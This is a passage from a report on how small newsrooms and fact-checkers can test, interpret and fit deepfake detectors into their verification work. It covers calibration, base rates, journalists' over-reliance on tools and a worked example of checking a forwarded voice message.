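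When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83% to 89% of cases, usually by spotting a fake that the classifier had missed. Mismatched eyes and badly drawn mouths were the most common clues.

The human result does not show that reporters can do without software, because it comes from one trained person and some of the fakes came from generators, such as StyleGAN3 and Midjourney v6, that were already more than two years old. A reporter without that training would probably do worse on current fakes. The tools may also work less well on forwarded files than the table suggests, because the test images came from research collections and had not passed through WhatsApp or Facebook. The gap of one percentage point between Forensically and FaceOnLive does not show which is better, because the two groups of tools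 received different images.

### WITNESS's cases and its checklist

Fact-checkers send suspected deepfakes to WITNESS's forensic specialists. According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give a reliable result in 36% of the cases analysed, which date from March 2023 to April 2025. Audio made up 64% of the cases, video 31% and images 5%. The cases came from Africa (30%), Asia (28%), Europe (28%) and Latin America (14%).

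WITNESS does not report the number of cases, so the margin of error is unknown. The sample also leans towards hard files, since organisations have little reason to refer easy ones. The failure rate across all suspicious files could therefore be lower, though a newsroom without the specialists' tools might do worse. The tools were not necessarily right in the other 64% of cases, because nobody can independently establish the truth about many leaked recordings.

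Two cases show that publicly available detectors can give conflicting or wrong results. In Mexico, a viral picture appeared to show President López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo. Journalists ran two versions, an original photo and a deepfake, through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector marked the original as manipulated. WITNESS's specialists later used better tools to establish that the viral image was manipulated. In Myanmar, online detectors flagged a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon, as fake.

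From such cases and from interviews, anlen and Wojciak developed the TRIED benchmark, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. It asks developers, regulators and others to judge a tool on six considerations:

- Whether it copes with real-world files, including compressed video, noisy audio and unfamiliar formats.
- Whether it explains its results and states its limits in language that users understand.
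- Whether the intended users can afford it, operate it, run it on a poor connection and trust it with sensitive files.
- Whether its developers trained and tested it on a fair range of people, languages and places.
- Whether they keep it up to date, and withdraw it from public use if they stop.
- Whether it fits into a wider process of verification and does not pose as the final answer.

TRIED is a checklist. It doesn't include a fixed set of test files for scoring detectors, which is what "benchmark" usually means in AI research. A developer could therefore answer every question well and still sell a detector that misses half the fakes. A small organisation can best use the list as questions to ask a vendor before paying. The question about updates is easy to forget, and some fact-checkers told anlen and Wojciak that they overlook maintenance when they evaluate tools.

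### A test on the team's own files

None of these studies shows how a detector will handle the voice messages that listeners send to a radio station in Kumasi, but the station can run a small test itself. It needs at least 30 files that it knows are genuine, such as interviews and voice notes that staff recorded. Staff should send them through the apps that listeners use, so that they are compressed in the same way. The files should include the languages, accents and background noise that the station usually deals with. Each should be a separate recording, because 30 clips from one interview would mostly test one voice and one microphone. Staff then run all the files through the detector and count the false alarms.

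A detector that raises no false alarms on 30 genuine files could still have a false-alarm rate well above zero. If it wrongly flags a share p of files like these, the chance that it passes 30 in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is about 21% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a clean result would not be very surprising, but it falls to about 4% at a rate of 10%.

Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on the true rate, p, at the value that would give a clean result 5% of the time. For a reasonably large number of files, n, this limit is about 3 divided by n, a shortcut called the rule of three. After a clean result on 30 files, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 10%.

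A false-alarm rate of 10% would still be a problem, because at that rate half the flagged files in the invented example near the start were genuine. The team would need to test 60 genuine files without a false alarm to lower the upper limit to 5%, and 300 to lower it to 1%. A single false alarm among 30 files raises the limit to about 15%.

Hive correctly classified all 21 genuine images in Deshmukh and colleagues' published test, but by the same arithmetic, its actual false-alarm rate on images of that kind could be as high as about 14%.

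The team also needs to test the detector on fakes, since a program that called everything genuine would never raise a false alarm. It can use items that fact-checkers have already traced to an AI tool, and make a few more with current generators, using the voices or faces of staff who agree to it. The team should send all these fakes through the same apps. Small numbers again leave a wide margin of error. If the detector catches 20 of 30 fakes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. That is precise enough to rule out a very poor tool, but not to choose between two decent ones.

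Reality Defender's free monthly allowance would cover 30 genuine images and 20 fakes, but no audio. The team should record the date and the threshold, and repeat the test when the vendor updates the detector or a major new generator appears. A good result applies only to files like those in the sample, not to fakes altered to evade detectors.

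## Reading a result: scores, explanations and over-reliance

Detectors often return only a percentage, and what it measures varies by site. In the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of WITNESS describe tests of free and low-cost detectors from February 2024. The test images included screenshots of AI-made avatars from videos supporting a military coup in West Africa. One screenshot received a score of "70% human", and another got an 8.5% probability of being AI-generated. Both results wrongly suggested that the images were genuine. A reporter comparing them would also have to notice that a high number means "genuine" for the first score and "fake" for the second.

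### What a score of 70% means

If a detector gives a video a score of 70%, on a scale where 100% means fake, there is a 70% chance that the video is fake only if the detector is calibrated. A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often files with those scores turn out to be fake. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, writes this condition as P(fake | T = t) = t, where T is the score. Of all the files that score 0.9, for example, 90% should be fake. A score of 70% does not mean that AI made 70% of the video, or that the detector is right 70% of the time.

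Researchers usually use the expected calibration error to measure how far a detector's scores are from the actual share of fakes. They sort test files into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of fakes in it. Then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.10 means the scores are off by ten percentage points on average.

The same detector can be well calibrated on one collection of files and badly calibrated on the next. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) measures this for a single system. The calibration error was between 3 and 9 percentage points on most collections, 13 on images from Facebook, and 48 on a set of degraded files that were mostly fake. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of files that circulated online in 2024, the detector's scores were too low. About 87% of the files it scored at around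 65% were fake.

Developers who have labelled examples of the right kind can correct the scores by fitting a calibrator, a much simpler second program that converts each raw score into the share of fakes actually found at that score. Biswas tried this with three detectors trained on face swaps. When the calibrator was fitted on labelled files from the same generator as the test files, the calibration error fell to between 0.8 and 6 percentage points, even for detectors that could barely tell fakes from genuine files. But when Biswas fitted a calibrator on familiar fakes and applied it to unfamiliar generators, the error rose almost in a straight line as the detector's ability fell (a correlation of −0.98). A newsroom with a suspicious file rarely knows which generator made it, so it has to assume that the calibrator was not fitted on fakes from that generator.

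Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If half the files in a collection are fake, a program that returns 50% for every file is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user distinguish the real files from the fake ones.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors, partly on mobile-phone videos of everyday activities. According to Biswas, its data show that detectors' confidence is poorly calibrated and is little help in judging whether a particular answer is correct. If that holds for commercial products too, a reporter has little reason to trust a 95% score much more than an 80% one.

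A small team can hardly check calibration itself. If ten of its test files score between 65% and 75% and seven of them are fake, the result matches the scores. But with only ten files, the true share of fakes among files with those scores could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### How common fakes are among the files

Even a detector with known error rates gives results that mean different things in different newsrooms, because the chance that a flagged file is fake also depends on how many of the incoming files are fake. Statisticians call that share the base rate. Bayes' rule combines it with the error rates:

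P(fake | flag) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, f is the share of genuine files it wrongly flags, and b is the base rate. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine files.

| Among 1,000 files | If 50 are fake | If 500 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 40 | 400 |
| Genuine files flagged | 95 | 50 |
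| Flags that are right | 40 of 135 (30%) | 400 of 450 (89%) |
| Fakes among the files not flagged | 10 of 865 (1%) | 100 of 550 (18%) |

In a newsroom that runs every picture it receives through a detector, where perhaps one in 20 is fake, most flags are false alarms. A fact-checking team that uses the same detector only on files it already has good reason to doubt can put more weight on a flag, but it should worry more that a file that passes is fake.

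An editor can do this calculation mentally by using odds. The detector flags 80% of fakes and 10% of genuine files, so a flag multiplies the odds that a file is fake by eight. If the base rate is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19 before the test and 8 to 19 after a flag, which is a probability of about 30%. If the editor initially put the chance of a fake at one in five, a flag would raise it to two in three.

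The base rate also affects what a percentage score means. Suppose a vendor calibrated its detector on a collection in which half the files were fake. For a file from that collection, a score of 70% means a 70% chance that it is fake. If only 5% of a newsroom's files are fake, and they otherwise resemble the vendor's, the same score means about an 11% chance.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly, so an editor should try a low and a high guess and check whether the conclusion holds for both. A file's circumstances can justify a higher guess, as with the Tulsa recording, which came from an anonymous sender on the Friday before a party vote. But the editor should count each reason for doubt only once. If a voice sounds suspiciously flat and the detector also responds to flatness, the detector's flag adds less evidence than the calculation implies.

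### Dungeons & Deepfakes

Few reporters on deadline will do this arithmetic, and researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and their colleagues have studied what journalists do instead. To find out first what journalists wanted, Sohrawardi, Seng and colleagues interviewed 11 who worked on verification, seven of them in North America, for about 40 minutes each for *DeFaking Deepfakes*. The interviewees cared more about accuracy than speed. Most would accept more false alarms if the tool missed fewer fakes, although one pointed out that a false alarm might undermine people who had recorded real events. The journalists also wanted to know the reasons for a result, so that they could investigate them and explain them in their articles.

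The researchers designed the DeFake tool around these answers. Its first screen shows a verdict and a "fakeness" percentage for the whole video. Users can then go to a timeline that uses colour to mark each moment as fake, suspicious or real, with separate results for different kinds of analysis, such as checks for inconsistencies between frames or signs of altered audio. The designers put the simple result first so that the details would not distract users.

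To see how journalists would use the tool under pressure, the researchers borrowed from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes a situation, players choose what to do, and every choice has consequences. Scott Morgan, a radio reporter who played an early version of the researchers' game over Zoom, wrote about it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. He played an editor at a large news agency. A colleague showed him a post from Elon Musk's verified account announcing that Musk was leaving Tesla and naming his successor. Morgan could phone the company, look for a contact there or examine the successor's account. Most of these attempts turned up nothing useful, while the number of people who had seen the post kept growing. Three buttons stayed on the screen throughout, letting him publish the story as real, publish it as fake or publish nothing.

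Morgan held back because the successor's account had posted only once. Tesla's shares fell 5% in the game before he learned that Musk's account had been hacked. In two further scenarios, he judged videos of Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official, and of a former campaign manager for Joe Biden. DeFake rated both as probably fake. Morgan thought he did better in these rounds, but the tool only confirmed his suspicions about the circumstances. He also admitted that it is easier to be suspicious in a game when one expects trick questions.

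In *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 24 US journalists breaking-news scenarios with videos to verify and access to the DeFake detector. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* reports that participants generally began with traditional methods, such as contacting sources they already knew. They turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles, including a lack of time. They checked videos more thoroughly when the social or political stakes were high.

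A few participants relied too much on DeFake, especially when its result matched their first impression. This combines automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, with confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. A reporter who thinks a video looks fake may stop making calls after seeing a high score, but would probably have kept going after a low one. Mistakes are therefore most likely to get into print when they agree with the reporter's hunch.

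The researchers later ran the role-play in Bangladesh. CSIRO's *Towards an All in One Media Forensics Tool* (2025), the announcement of a talk by team member Matthew Wright, gives the number of Bangladeshi journalists as 11 and mentions related research with 30 US intelligence analysts. Across the two countries, time pressure, the likely impact of the story and an explicit reason for suspicion all influenced when journalists used the tool, and both biases appeared again. The studies show that professional training in verification doesn't prevent over-reliance, but they cannot show how often it leads to errors in published stories, because the groups were small and were playing a game with a tool the researchers had built.

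A first impression is a poor basis for confidence. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged real videos and deepfakes. They correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but were equally confident about both. Journalists may also be too ready to suspect that genuine material is AI-made. *GenAI Mirage* (2023) calls this readiness "impostor bias" and recommends shielding analysts from information they don't need.

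A newsroom can easily apply that advice by having one person examine the file and write down a judgement, with reasons, before anyone runs the detector. The investigator in Rettinger and colleagues' test of free tools worked in this order. If the judgement and the detector's score agree, the agreement counts as evidence because neither influenced the other. If the reporter sees the score first, their judgement may simply repeat it.

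DeFake's developers cautioned against releasing detectors until journalists better understand the tools' limits. They have since turned the role-play into a training program and tried it in a small pilot. Wright also worked with Andrea Hickerson, the University of Mississippi's journalism dean, on a book called *Fake-Checking*. It teaches journalists to combine software with editorial judgement and checks on sources, according to the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026).

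### A percentage or a yes or no

Reporters at the June 2026 workshop wanted a yes or no instead of a 70% rating, and Schellmann and colleagues write that readers also just want to know whether an image is genuine. A reporter who publishes a 70% rating will have to explain it, and often can't, because the tool gives no reason for the number. The workshop paper urges developers to build tools together with reporters and to let reporters judge whether the tools are useful.

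The complaint is reasonable, because an editor has to decide whether to publish and an uncalibrated 70% looks more precise than it is. In anlen and Vázquez Llorente's tests, a tool rated a downloaded copy of a fake robocall in President Biden's voice 74% "likely to be fake". When they played the call aloud and recorded it, the tool rated the recording highly likely to be real. The 74% applied to one copy of the call on one day, but a reader could easily have taken it for a fact about the call itself.

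But a yes-or-no answer comes from the same score and doesn't show how far the file was from the threshold. The developer who chose the threshold may have had other customers in mind, such as a social media company that scans millions of posts and has to keep false alarms extremely rare. Most of the journalists interviewed for DeFake preferred extra false alarms to missed fakes. The base rate matters just as much. In the example with 50 fakes among 1,000 files, a "fake" verdict would be wrong seven times out of ten.

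A plain "real" can also lead readers to believe more than the detector tested. The two WITNESS researchers used an AI image editor to replace a car with a tank in a genuine photograph of Ukrainian refugees. A detector rated the edited image as not likely to be AI-generated. Most of the picture was a real photograph, but the tank, the newsworthy part, was AI-generated.

Wrong verdicts can harm innocent people. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI labels on social media, notes that photojournalists have lost jobs or had their archives withdrawn over alterations such as removing an object or darkening smoke. A false flag could bring a similar accusation against a photographer who altered nothing, who would then have to produce records to prove it. The paper recommends that displays show the basis for a flag, the conditions under which the detector was evaluated, and how it tends to fail.

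Switching to yes or no would not address the reporters' second complaint, that they cannot explain the result, because a verdict without reasons is as opaque as a percentage without them. In *Designing Deepfake Detection Systems*, Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners in several sectors, who shared this worry about opaque tools. According to the Reuters Institute article, both formats are hard to interpret without knowing what the developers trained the detector to find, which data they used, and when they last updated it.

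There is a better case for letting the editor decide whether a clip is fake, with the detector's output as one reason for the decision. The editor can then write that a tool flagged the clip, that the tool had wrongly flagged two of the newsroom's 30 genuine test recordings, and that the person in the clip was in another city that day. Readers can understand this without knowing what a score of 0.7 means.

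### Explanations, limits and "inconclusive"

Developers most often try to make results easier to use by marking the parts of an image, or the moments in a recording, that influenced the score. For an image, the software estimates how strongly each area affected the score and colours it accordingly. The resulting map explains the score but doesn't necessarily show where somebody altered the picture. Biswas found that weaker detectors produced maps that were less faithful to what the detector had actually relied on (a correlation of 0.94 between faithfulness and detector ability). Editors are most likely to want an explanation for a puzzling file from a new generator, but that is when the map is least reliable.

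Marked images help people to some extent. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 381 UK residents judged pictures of faces with advice from an AI system. Visual explanations made participants more accurate and increased their trust in the system, but participants often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. So the explanations did not solve the problem seen in the role-play, and greater trust in a faulty detector could make it worse.

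Explanations in words are easier to read, though the evidence for them is thin. In a test of *LayLens* (2025), a tool that describes signs of manipulation in everyday language, 15 participants preferred the simplified text to a more technical version in 65.3% of cases. They found it clearer but did not rate it as significantly more accurate. Each participant analysed ten images, all of them manipulated, so the test could not show whether a fluent explanation would persuade someone to believe a false alarm. Ahmed, Busireddy and Dey (2025), in *Enhancing Image Comprehension*, wrote explanations for 15 altered or synthetic images and found that explanations that included context did better with users on every measure than those without it. Such context usually comes from reporting, so a detector alone could not supply it.

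Another remedy is to state the tool's limits next to the result. Saniat "John" Sohrawardi, the lead developer of DeFake, wants tools to describe their best and worst cases, and to warn users about problems such as poor lighting or heavy compression. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this idea with 400 people. Each participant judged two sets of 32 face images with advice that they were told came from an AI system. They were also told that the system wrongly flagged 3% of real images in one round, and that a different system wrongly flagged 30% in the other. The researchers had actually fixed the advice in advance, without using an AI system, so that it was wrong half the time in both rounds.

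Participants who learned that a system often mistook real images for fakes were more likely to believe it when it called an image real. That makes sense if the system flags anything slightly doubtful, because few fakes would then get past it. But if two systems both catch 80% of fakes and half the images are fake, a "real" verdict is right 83% of the time from the system that wrongly flags 3% of real images, and only 78% of the time from the one that wrongly flags 30%. To judge how far to trust a "real" verdict, users need to know how many fakes the tool misses as well as its false-alarm rate.

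A tool can also return "inconclusive". The invented detector near the start of the report, which received 1,000 files including 100 fakes, shows the benefit. Suppose it labelled files fake if they scored at least 0.9, genuine if they scored below 0.5, and inconclusive if they scored in between. Of the 88 files labelled fake, 80% would actually be fake. Of the 820 labelled genuine, only ten would be fake. A person would review the remaining 92 files, 20 of them fake. DeFake's "suspicious" category works similarly.

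Real detectors are less reliable at withholding wrong answers about unfamiliar material. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) describes an image detector, trained on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion, that withheld its answer when its confidence was low. On new Stable Diffusion images, it withheld all of its wrong answers and less than 2% of its right ones. On images from another generator, GLIDE, it withheld only 30% of its wrong answers. A stricter rule that combined several measures of uncertainty withheld 88% of the wrong answers but also 90% of the right ones, so a fact-checker would have received "inconclusive" for about nine in ten GLIDE images.

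Some of those measures come from running a file through a network many times with slightly different internal settings. If the outputs vary widely, the detector is uncertain. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six detectors and mapped where in an image the uncertainty lay. In one experiment, they tested detectors on a type of fake left out of the training data. With the FaceSwap method left out, one detector got only 18% of the test files right, with an average uncertainty of 0.193. With the Neural Textures method left out, it got 71% right, yet its uncertainty was higher, at 0.252. A user who relied on the uncertainty figure would have trusted the detector more in the FaceSwap test, where it got most files wrong.

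These last experiments measured software and did not test whether a reporter who sees "inconclusive" will investigate further or drop the story. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (November 2026), a study of how well people spot deepfakes, still lists detector probabilities and uncertainty displays among the things researchers should test with users.

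## Fitting a check into newsroom work

Running a detector is a small part of checking a file. Someone first has to save the file and put it into a form the tool accepts, then later weigh the score against other evidence and decide what to publish. The example below follows one audio clip through these steps. The newsroom, the clip and the times are illustrative.

At 3 p.m. a listener forwards a 40-second voice message to the WhatsApp number of a local news site with a staff of three. In the message, a voice that sounds like the mayor's tells a friend that a building contract is already his. The site sends out its newsletter at 6 p.m.

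### One clip, from arrival to decision

The reporter on duty saves the voice message itself and works only on a copy. Playing the message aloud and recording it on another phone, though easier, loses detail, and a re-recording of this kind reversed one detector's verdict on the fake Biden robocall. WhatsApp labels the message as forwarded but doesn't name the original sender, so the reporter asks the listener where it came from. Twenty minutes later the listener replies that somebody posted it in a neighbourhood group. Outsiders can't search such groups, which *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes as incubators of disinformation and deepfake propaganda in Sudan.

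Reporters usually have to take a file out of the app to test it. *A Comprehensive Survey with Critical Analysis for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2024) found that very few internet-calling or social media platforms had announced a detector for fake speech.

WhatsApp stores voice messages in a format called Opus, which some detectors may not accept. Converting the copy to MP3 would compress it a second time. Converting it to WAV, an uncompressed format, loses no further detail, but the file grows from about 100 kilobytes to nearly 4 megabytes. On a slow connection that uploads a quarter of a megabit per second, the larger file would take two minutes to send instead of three seconds. The reporter converts the file with a free program on the newsroom's own computer, because a conversion website would put the recording on one more outside server.

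Choosing a tool can use up the rest of the afternoon if nobody has done it in advance. In *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers*, Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues (2022) put the number of tools available to fact-checkers at 133. Princeton's newsroom guide has a newer list, but Chen's introduction on the center's blog notes that the center has not tested every tool on it. The reporter needs a tool that handles speech in the mayor's language. The length of the clip matters too. The speech detector in *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026), for example, works on four-second segments, so this clip would give it ten to analyze. The detector was 87% accurate on the In-The-Wild test collection.

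A watermark check is a sensible first choice for a picture because it is quick and a match is strong evidence. In July 2026, a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that detection tools eventually identified it by its invisible watermark.

By 3:40 the file is ready, but the site's detector plan allows only one user, and the colleague with the password is in a courtroom. The reporter logs in at 4:00. The analysis takes two minutes and returns a score of 81%, on a scale where 100% means fake. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (Pascu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech detector that runs about 40% faster than earlier software, which would save less than a minute here.

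The reporter then compares the score with other evidence. Gazis and colleagues recommend looking for the first post, the accounts that spread the file and signs that they coordinated. The mayor's office denies everything at 4:40, but it might also deny a genuine recording. The reporter has called a number the newsroom already had, which is sensible because Schellmann and colleagues warn that journalists often cannot tell whether they are talking to a human on a call. Such a call would be less useful in some countries. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* lists limited access to official sources, and their poor reliability, among the main difficulties for Sudanese fact-checkers.

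In the clip, the voice mentions meeting the friend "this morning". The earliest copy the reporter can find dates from today, and the council's video stream shows the mayor in the chamber until noon. This suggests the clip may be fake, although somebody could have recorded it on an earlier day.

At 5:20 the reporter writes up the check. The *Newsroom verification checklist* (2025), published by the software vendor ATC, includes whether staff have documented the whole workflow, tagged the item's verification status and left a clear audit trail. The note should record where the file came from, which copy the reporter tested, the tool, the date and the exact result. Vendors update their detectors, so the same file may get a different score next month.

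Such a record also helps defend genuine material. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video surfaced of his earlier encounter with the Department of Homeland Security, and many people online insisted it was AI-generated. A commentary published by the journalism institute Poynter recommends borrowing the legal idea of a chain of custody, which documents who has handled a piece of evidence.

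At 5:40 the editor decides whether to report on the clip, since doing so could spread it further. For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023) interviewed an editor who weighs how far a claim has spread, how much harm it could do and whether reporting on it would amplify it. This clip has already reached several groups, so the newsletter reports that it is circulating, that the mayor denies it, and what the council video shows.

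In this invented timetable, the detector ran for two of the 160 minutes. Real proportions will vary, but the fact-checkers in Dierickx and colleagues' study also described work that depends mainly on people. One of the study's user stories, which combine answers from several interviews, describes a fact-checker who considers the phone her most important tool.

### Four ways to connect a detector

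A newsroom can reduce the copying and converting by connecting a detector more closely to the software it already uses, but closer connections generally need more skill and upkeep.

| Connection | Skills needed to set it up | Upkeep | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate website | Opening an account | Passwords, payments, watching for new prices and limits | Staff move every file and copy every result by hand |
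| Browser extension | Installing it | Updates, and checking that it still works after the browser changes | Only works on a computer with the right browser |
| API in the publishing system | A developer, or a ready-made plug-in | Access keys, software updates, repeated testing | Many false alarms if it checks everything |
| Messaging tipline | Setting up an account and tipline software | Somebody to answer messages every day | Collects files, but needs a detector behind it |

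A separate website suits an organisation that checks a few files a month, because it needs little maintenance between cases. Somebody should still log in occasionally, so that the team doesn't discover a new price or an expired password on the day it needs the tool.

Browser extensions remove some of the steps. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) notes that developers publish most verification tools as standalone models that require technical expertise. The tool it describes lets a journalist paste a link or upload a file in one place. It is part of a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 active users.

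Pascu and colleagues' browser extension analyses audio on the user's own computer, so a source's recording never leaves the newsroom, and it needs no other setup. To make this possible, they used only the first layers of a large speech model, with a very simple classifier on top. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to wrongly flag the same share of genuine recordings as the share of fakes it misses. Across six collections not used for training, the rate averaged 8.4% with the first seven of the model's 24 layers and 16.9% with all of them. It was 14.4% on the one collection that covered 38 languages. These figures may be slightly optimistic, since the team chose seven layers because that number did best on these same collections.

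Newsrooms can use an API to check material automatically while an editor prepares to publish it. In September 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, launched a tool called Made by Humans with the payment-software company Flip-Pay. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that the tool runs text, images, video and audio through several detectors, including Pangram and Identifai, and can display a warning inside the publishing system.

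Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet* that by November newsrooms could also use a WordPress plug-in or a dashboard for manual checks. An editor must review flagged material before overriding the warning, and the system records which checks took place. Other newsrooms are trying the system, but Abu-Fadel found no accuracy or false-alarm rates in the announcement.

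The argument for checking everything is that some fakes come from sources that journalists would normally trust. Ponsford cites an AI-manipulated picture from a Thai police force, supposedly of detectives who had dressed as showgirls for a drugs bust. Newspapers around the world published it. In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised use of AI. That figure needs some caution because Press Gazette sells a remedy for this problem.

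The argument against checking every picture is that fakes are rare, so most warnings will be false. Suppose a site publishes 20 genuine pictures a day and its detector wrongly flags 5% of them. Editors will see about one false warning a day, or 250 in a working year, and perhaps a handful of fakes. By the time a fake arrives, they may be used to clicking past the warning.

A tipline brings in files from private groups that journalists can't search. Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, interviewed 38 people at 29 fact-checking organisations between October 2023 and January 2024, when conversational tiplines were still in development. If a tipline sends each file to a detector, it is safer to send the score to staff and give the sender only a finished finding. A sender who received the score could forward an unexplained percentage to the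 group the file came from.

### A newsroom at the mercy of its suppliers

A working connection can break when a supplier changes its product. Schellmann and colleagues describe this happening at an unnamed news organisation that was one of the first to adopt C2PA, the standard for provenance data. The organisation uses other companies' software to bring in, edit, archive and publish its photos, and a photo's C2PA record survives only if every program it passes through preserves it.

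The program that imports the photos initially stripped out the records, and the newsroom had to persuade the program's supplier to fix the problem. When the archive's supplier later moved its product to the cloud, the newsroom at first thought the new version was removing the records too. It was not, but staff learned how exposed they were to other companies' decisions and that they would have to keep testing.

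The final program, the content management system that publishes the photos, still doesn't support C2PA. The newsroom is talking to that supplier too and hopes this will change. For now the records stay intact inside the organisation, but the system strips them before publication, so readers don't see them.

The audience then has to take the newsroom's word that the record exists. An icon or checkmark might help, but someone would have to explain it to readers. Schellmann and colleagues think another credential might even weaken the brand of a well-known national outlet, while a local newsroom that runs national or international news might gain trust from it.

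Publishing the full record can reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source, so some newsrooms send photographers to hostile places with cameras that do not use C2PA. Their pictures, like those of many freelancers, would appear as unverified next to authenticated ones.

This newsroom did persuade one supplier to change its software, but a three-person site on the cheapest plan probably has much less influence. It can still test the programs it uses by taking one photo with a C2PA record through all of them, checking after each step whether the record is still there, and repeating the test after any major update.

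The same risk applies to detectors. A newsroom that uses Made by Humans depends on Press Gazette and Flip-Pay, which depend on Pangram, Identifai and other suppliers. If a supplier changes its model, the warnings may change even if the newsroom changes nothing.

In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reviewed about 200 publications, from older work on the sociology of journalism to recent studies of language models. They conclude that vendors drive most adoption with little involvement from journalists, and that decisions editors once made are moving to vendors and platforms. This can happen with a detector in the publishing system, because a vendor that sets the threshold also decides which stories an editor has to stop and review.

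### How fact-checking teams use software

Studies show that fact-checkers rely heavily on one another. Procter and colleagues interviewed eight people in late 2021, some at the independent British fact-checking organisation Full Fact and the others at a large British news organisation. At Full Fact, every fact-check needed at least three people, and a complicated one could involve eight or ten. The reviewer rebuilt the whole body of evidence, and so did almost as much work as the writer. This caught mistakes and meant that more than one person understood the subject. Staff also used the organisation's old fact-checks as starting points for new ones.

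A small organisation can't easily copy this. Dierickx and colleagues interviewed 19 journalists, fact-checkers and managers, most of them in the Nordic countries. One user story based on the interviews describes a three-person organisation where only one member regularly checks facts. Another describes a team of three that publishes about 20 fact-checks a year and spends much of its time on media literacy. Three people could review every fact-check at that rate, but not at 20 a week.

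Fact-checkers also have to keep up with a changing set of tools. A manager in the same report gets about 20 requests a year from researchers and start-ups to test new software, some of it irrelevant to his work. A useful tool may go unused because it requires training or because staff already know another that does the same job. Familiar tools also disappear. Two of the four user stories mention CrowdTangle, Facebook's service for tracking posts, which Meta shut down in August 2024. Schellmann and colleagues write that reporters lose a lot of time finding out which tools have changed or vanished.

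The interviewees mostly saw software as a source of leads. A Finnish fact-checker told Dierickx and colleagues that tools were not magic wands, and compared using them to assembling a puzzle from small fragments. At Full Fact, a data scientist had built a program that listed claims from the British media each morning. The list took about five minutes to read and had led to two or three published fact-checks in the previous few months. He had refused to build a program that decided which claims were worth checking, because fact-checkers told him that each decision took hours of debate.

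In research published in 2023, fifteen fact-checking specialists interviewed between November 2021 and March 2022 saw deepfakes as a problem for the future. They had met few political deepfakes, mostly satire, and thought that a famous person could easily refute one. Genuine videos with false descriptions gave them much more trouble. Some did worry about fake voice messages in countries that rely on WhatsApp. One complained that a result of 67% meant nothing to him, and reporters at the 2026 workshop had a similar complaint about 70%.

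The fakes have since arrived, and most of the suspected ones in WITNESS's analysis were audio. Fact-checkers' use of software changed more slowly. In Wolfe and Mitra's interviews, organisations already used generative AI for transcription, translation and image analysis, but using it to detect synthetic content was still only an idea. (The interviews were about generative AI, so some of these organisations may already have had dedicated detectors.)

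By late 2026 some small newsrooms used detectors routinely, at least for text. Mintz (2026), who edits a small nonprofit outlet, writes in *AI detectors become must-have software for anyone working in journalism* that he runs Pangram on job applications, freelance pitches, emails and statements from local government. He usually does so on a hunch, and he often takes no action on the result. Checking on a hunch avoids many of the false warnings that come from scanning everything, but it invites confirmation bias.

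His habits may not be typical. *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), a study of local journalism, cites earlier surveys in which most journalists used AI mainly to help with text and few considered using it to verify content.

A detector also can't solve the older problem of genuine footage with a false description. Newsrooms therefore have to check the place, date and source even when the detector's result seems clear.

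### A minimum procedure for a team of three

The following procedure fits on one page. It assigns the roles of reporter, checker and editor, which the three people can rotate.

1. Before any suspicious file arrives, the team chooses a detector for each type of media and tests it on its own files. It also makes sure that somebody can log in when the account holder is away.
2. The reporter saves the original file, notes who sent it and when, and asks for an earlier copy.
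3. Before anyone runs a detector, the reporter writes down what the file is supposed to show, whether it seems genuine, and why.
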